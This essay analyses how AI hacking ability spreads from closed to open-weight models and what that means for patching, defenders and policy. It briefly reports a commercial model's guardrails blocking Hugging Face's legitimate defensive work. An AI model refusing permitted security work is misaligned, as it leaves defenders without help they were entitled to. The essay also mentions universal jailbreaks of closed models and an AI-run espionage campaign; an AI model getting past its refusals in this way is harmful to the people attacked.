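If a dangerous capability is going to spread, defenders can at least prepare for it. They have from when it first appears in a frontier model until it becomes widely available, a period the policy researcher Helen Toner called an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Toner's argument rests on how quickly the cost of matching any fixed level of AI ability falls, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. A skill that once needed a world-class computing cluster may need only a gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Governments could control uranium at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Permanently restricting AI that can hack would become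 similarly intrusive, and would still fail.

Toner therefore favours using the buffer to strengthen defences, and lengthening it where possible. Delaying the spread of the capability would lengthen it, as would forecasting the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. She acknowledges that this could fail if the buffer is too short, if infrastructure operators prove too hard to reform, or if someone invents a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

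Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable, is the clearest attempt so far to use such a head start. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note that they proposed a similar coalition of software makers in 2025. They support early access but think it achieves little by itself. The partners are mostly large, industry-leading American firms, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to use a new tool even if they get access to it.

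They draw a comparison with China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept infections low for two years but left many elderly people poorly vaccinated when it ended. They want governments to avoid the same mistake by choosing which defenders need help first, paying for tools that work in a real hospital or waterworks, and sending engineers to install them.

Early access also has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that it delays the benefits of new models, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that governments and companies are spending on restrictions while underfunding work to make systems more secure. That is a fair criticism of how they have used the buffer, but a much weaker argument against having one, since the security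 work would be harder without it.

### How far open models trail

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model to the closed model closest to it in performance and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short-task result more because it had only a few simulated networks.

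Other estimates are similar. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of a model from four months earlier. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months. Lyptus also found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists GLM-5.3's score on that index as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

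Epoch counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 had been available since August. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day between new releases, even though the open model hasn't changed. Defenders need to know how long they had before an open model caught up, which was only four or five months, from March or April to August.

The lag also varies between models. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend when Anthropic announced it in April. It scores 165 on the index, and no open model had matched that by late October. By this measure, the lag for the capability that caused most of the alarm was at least six months, although Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similar enough to say that comparable models have arrived.

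The lag between open-weight and closed models may be shorter when measured across all kinds of tasks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. That is a general measure, and a model can be closer to the frontier in some skills than in others.

### The lag against patching

Suppose a new closed model finds many flaws, and every one has a patch on the day the model appears. Owners patch half of the remaining machines every 100 days, as in Lohn and Jackson's model. If an open model with the same ability arrives after four months (122 days), 43% of machines are still unpatched. If it takes seven months (213 days), 23% are. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

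| Assumptions | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine gets the patch, half-life 100 days | 43% | 23% | 8% |
| Every machine gets it, half-life 30 days | 6% | 1% | under 1% |
| 15% never get it, half-life 100 days for the rest | 51% | 34% | 22% |
| 15% never get it, half-life 30 days for the rest | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| 15% never get it, half-life 100 days for the rest, and the patch comes out 60 days late | 70% | 44% | 25% |

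In the first two rows, a longer head start or faster patching can remove almost all of the exposure. The claim that exposure outlasts any head start therefore depends entirely on the machines that never get a patch, and anyone who thinks every machine eventually gets one should reject it.

Machines that never get a patch also limit what further delay can achieve. By the earlier figures for half-lives and tails, extending the head start from one year to two would help slightly less than halving the number of these machines would. In August, Z.ai took a much smaller precaution than either by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At a half-life of 100 days, a two-week delay reduces the number of unpatched machines by about 9%, not counting those that never get a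 patch.

The 100-day half-life comes from old data on desktop programs. Qualys' figures for 2025 are more favourable, and imply that about 18% of cases would still be open after four months and 12% after seven. But they cover flaws that CISA had publicly listed as under attack, which gave owners a strong reason to hurry. Owners have less reason to hurry over a flaw that an AI model found and nobody has exploited.

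Open-source projects had a backlog of AI-found flaws when GLM-5.3 came out, so owners had no patch to install for many of them. The assumption that every flaw has a patch on the first day is therefore far too optimistic.

A head start also helps defenders only with the flaws they find during it. Once an open model is available, attackers can use it on the next flaw from the day that flaw becomes public. The Firefox experiment showed that they may not even have to wait until then. If a flaw is announced in December 2026, close to 100% of machines are still unpatched at that point, because the patch has only just come out.

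Not all unpatched machines are in danger. Attackers have no use for most flaws, and a firewall can keep them from reaching many of the machines with flaws they could use. Owners can also use the head start to isolate or replace equipment they cannot patch, as many American waterworks did with their exposed control screens. If owners isolated half of the machines that never get a patch, the permanently exposed share would fall from 15% to 7.5%. Only machines that nobody patches, isolates or replaces stay exposed after the head start ends, and most of those belong to owners who don't know there is a problem.

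### What open models offer defenders

The strongest argument for openness is that defenders also need these tools and can't always get them from closed developers. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face first turned to a commercial frontier model for help. According to CEPA, an American think tank that works on Europe, the model's guardrails hindered this work because it apparently could not distinguish defence from attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which helped.

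Drawing on the break-in, ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, argues that open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near future for most countries and companies. Only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the most capable American models, and whoever approves them cannot know who will be attacked next.

Three months earlier, Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) had made the general case, describing software security as a race through four stages: detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and spreading the patch. Many people can work on all four in an open project, while a closed product depends on one company.

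The argument is convincing for detecting and verifying flaws and for responding to an attack in progress, but weaker for distributing patches. An attacker can use a model's output immediately, while a hospital that finds a flaw in its scanner must still wait for the manufacturer. Hugging Face itself notes that most old firmware is closed and unmaintained, and that AI is making this firmware easier to read, which mainly helps attackers when nobody is left to write a fix.

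Hugging Face also has skilled engineers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated. Delangue's claim is probably true for organisations able to run such a system, and a hosting company or security firm could run one for many customers. The system won't help a household with an old router unless the internet provider runs it.

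### Organisations that were not worth attacking

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that most discussion of whether AI favours attack or defence assumes that defenders will invest. Earlier theoretical work by Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when both sides invest little, extra investment tends to help the attacker, because the defender has probably missed any flaw the attacker finds. When both invest a lot, extra investment tends to help the defender, who can eventually find nearly every flaw. Google may reach that level of investment, but many organisations have barely started to invest.

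Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in cyber security in the previous year. Until recently this neglect made some sense, because there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals and most companies could expect to be left alone.

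Suppose a criminal needs 40 hours to break into a small firm and extort money from it, values an hour at $100, and makes $20,000 from one attempt in ten. Each attempt costs $4,000 and earns $2,000 on average, so the criminal looks for a better target. If an AI model reduces the work to four hours and $100 of computing, an attempt costs $500, and attacking the firm becomes profitable even though its security hasn't changed.

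Cheaper attacks can cause harm without any new kind of attack, and the harm may fall mainly on organisations that are slow to respond. Murphy and Stone's case for this doesn't depend on open weights, because a closed model could lower costs just as much. But it makes low prices and freedom from supervision important, and open models offer both. The main uncertainty is whether the rest of a criminal's work, such as negotiating ransoms and laundering money, becomes cheaper too.

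### Lambert's "open-weight Mythos" argument

In early autumn 2026, Lambert went further than he had in April. He wrote that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model that month, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He argued that the predictions of disaster were testable and were failing.

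PHP2Shell and a run of other serious disclosures that some people called "Black October" came next. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He accepted that "fine" was a poor word for a costly and difficult period in which the industry would have to change how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe. The distinction that matters most to him is between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

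The release of GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Glasswing's partners had spent months fixing their products, and large companies had issued unusually big batches of patches. An open release in April would have given attackers the same capability before any of that work was done, and Mythos also scored higher than GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index. But the slow progress on open-source flaws suggests that the head start removed only part of the danger, so the two cases may differ less than Glasswing's supporters hope.

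These objections don't refute Lambert's more important point, which is that an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and other stages must also succeed before anyone is harmed. A criminal using the Firefox exploit would still have to persuade people to visit the web page. Forecasts that equated the arrival of the capability with disaster left out these other stages.

But a month or two is far too short to judge the effect of an open-weight release, which is permanent. If the main danger is to machines that stay unpatched for years, the harm could be a steady series of break-ins at schools, clinics and small firms. None would look like an infrastructure collapse, and many would never make the news.

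### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop, the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

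Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) notes that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was at least about eight times the spring rate. The PHP2Shell flaws can't explain the increase, because the earliest known attempt to exploit them came on 17 October. People think AI played a part in many of the breaches, but the number of reports is an uncertain measure of attacks. A break-in at one supplier may require dozens of its customers to file separate reports.

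On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This is good evidence that attackers are trying, but it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did.

Together, the three reports fit Lambert's "acceleration" better than either catastrophe or business as usual. The timing also fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, but many other things changed that autumn. New closed models came out, attackers had time to build tools around older ones, and maintainers announced far more flaws than usual.

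The NCSC's finding that nearly all the attacks were preventable shows that the remedies already exist. But such attacks still succeed against organisations that don't follow good practice, and in the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, two thirds of British businesses had no policy of patching within two weeks. The finding is also consistent with *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, in which Sanabria (2026) saw no increase in zero-day attacks by September. Sanabria's best guess was that opportunistic criminals were doing so well with years-old flaws that they didn't need to create new exploits.

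### What open weights add when closed models are misused too

Criminals and spies also use closed models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude for the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, as Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's refusals on almost any subject, in two other closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attackers the NCSC described were buying resold access to closed models as well as running open ones.

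Many of these attacks would therefore continue if open models disappeared. Under the 2024 framework for marginal risk, the relevant number is how many would stop. The NCSC's finding, as CyberScoop reported it, doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so nobody can say what share of the autumn's increase came from open weights.

Once someone notices misuse of a closed model, its developer can respond. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts, and a closed developer can block a jailbreak for every user at once. The attackers then have to find a new way in, which takes time and may reveal who they are. Nobody can interrupt a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers. Open weights probably add little to what a well-funded state can do, since it can steal access or train its own models. They add more for criminals who attack thousands of small targets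 and would lose money if someone kept closing their accounts.

The effect of any single release is harder to estimate. If Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, attackers could have used Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out on 4 November, roughly ten weeks later. So although nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, its release put attackers only about ten weeks ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Those weeks still matter while owners are patching, because at a half-life of 100 days, the number of unpatched machines would have fallen by more than a third in that time. For a machine that never gets a patch, it makes almost no difference which of the two models came first.

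Shevlane and Dafoe objected to this kind of reasoning, which can excuse every release in turn. But rival models do limit what one careful developer or country can achieve by withholding a model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

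The lower score means the model fails twice as often, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%. This hardly matters for a single task, because an attacker can try again, but it could matter more in a long attack. If an attack needed ten steps in a row, each as hard as a task on the test and with no retries, the chance of completing it would fall from 37% to 12%. Real attackers can retry, so the true effect is probably between these two cases.

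Removing data about a skill from a model's training is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the skill, and removing the refusal brings it back, but a model that never learned the skill has to be taught it. However, much of the skill comes from other data. Lambert guessed in April that a model could learn most of Mythos's hacking skill by becoming extremely good at programming. The 81% figure suggests that he was largely right, and no developer is likely to remove programming from the training data.

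The removal also deprives defenders of this knowledge when they use the model to test their own systems. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on the missing material. The value of Moonshot's precaution depends on how much this retraining costs, which researchers could measure by trying to restore the original score. If it costs a few hundred dollars, the precaution will stop only casual users, and one person could retrain the model and share it with everyone.
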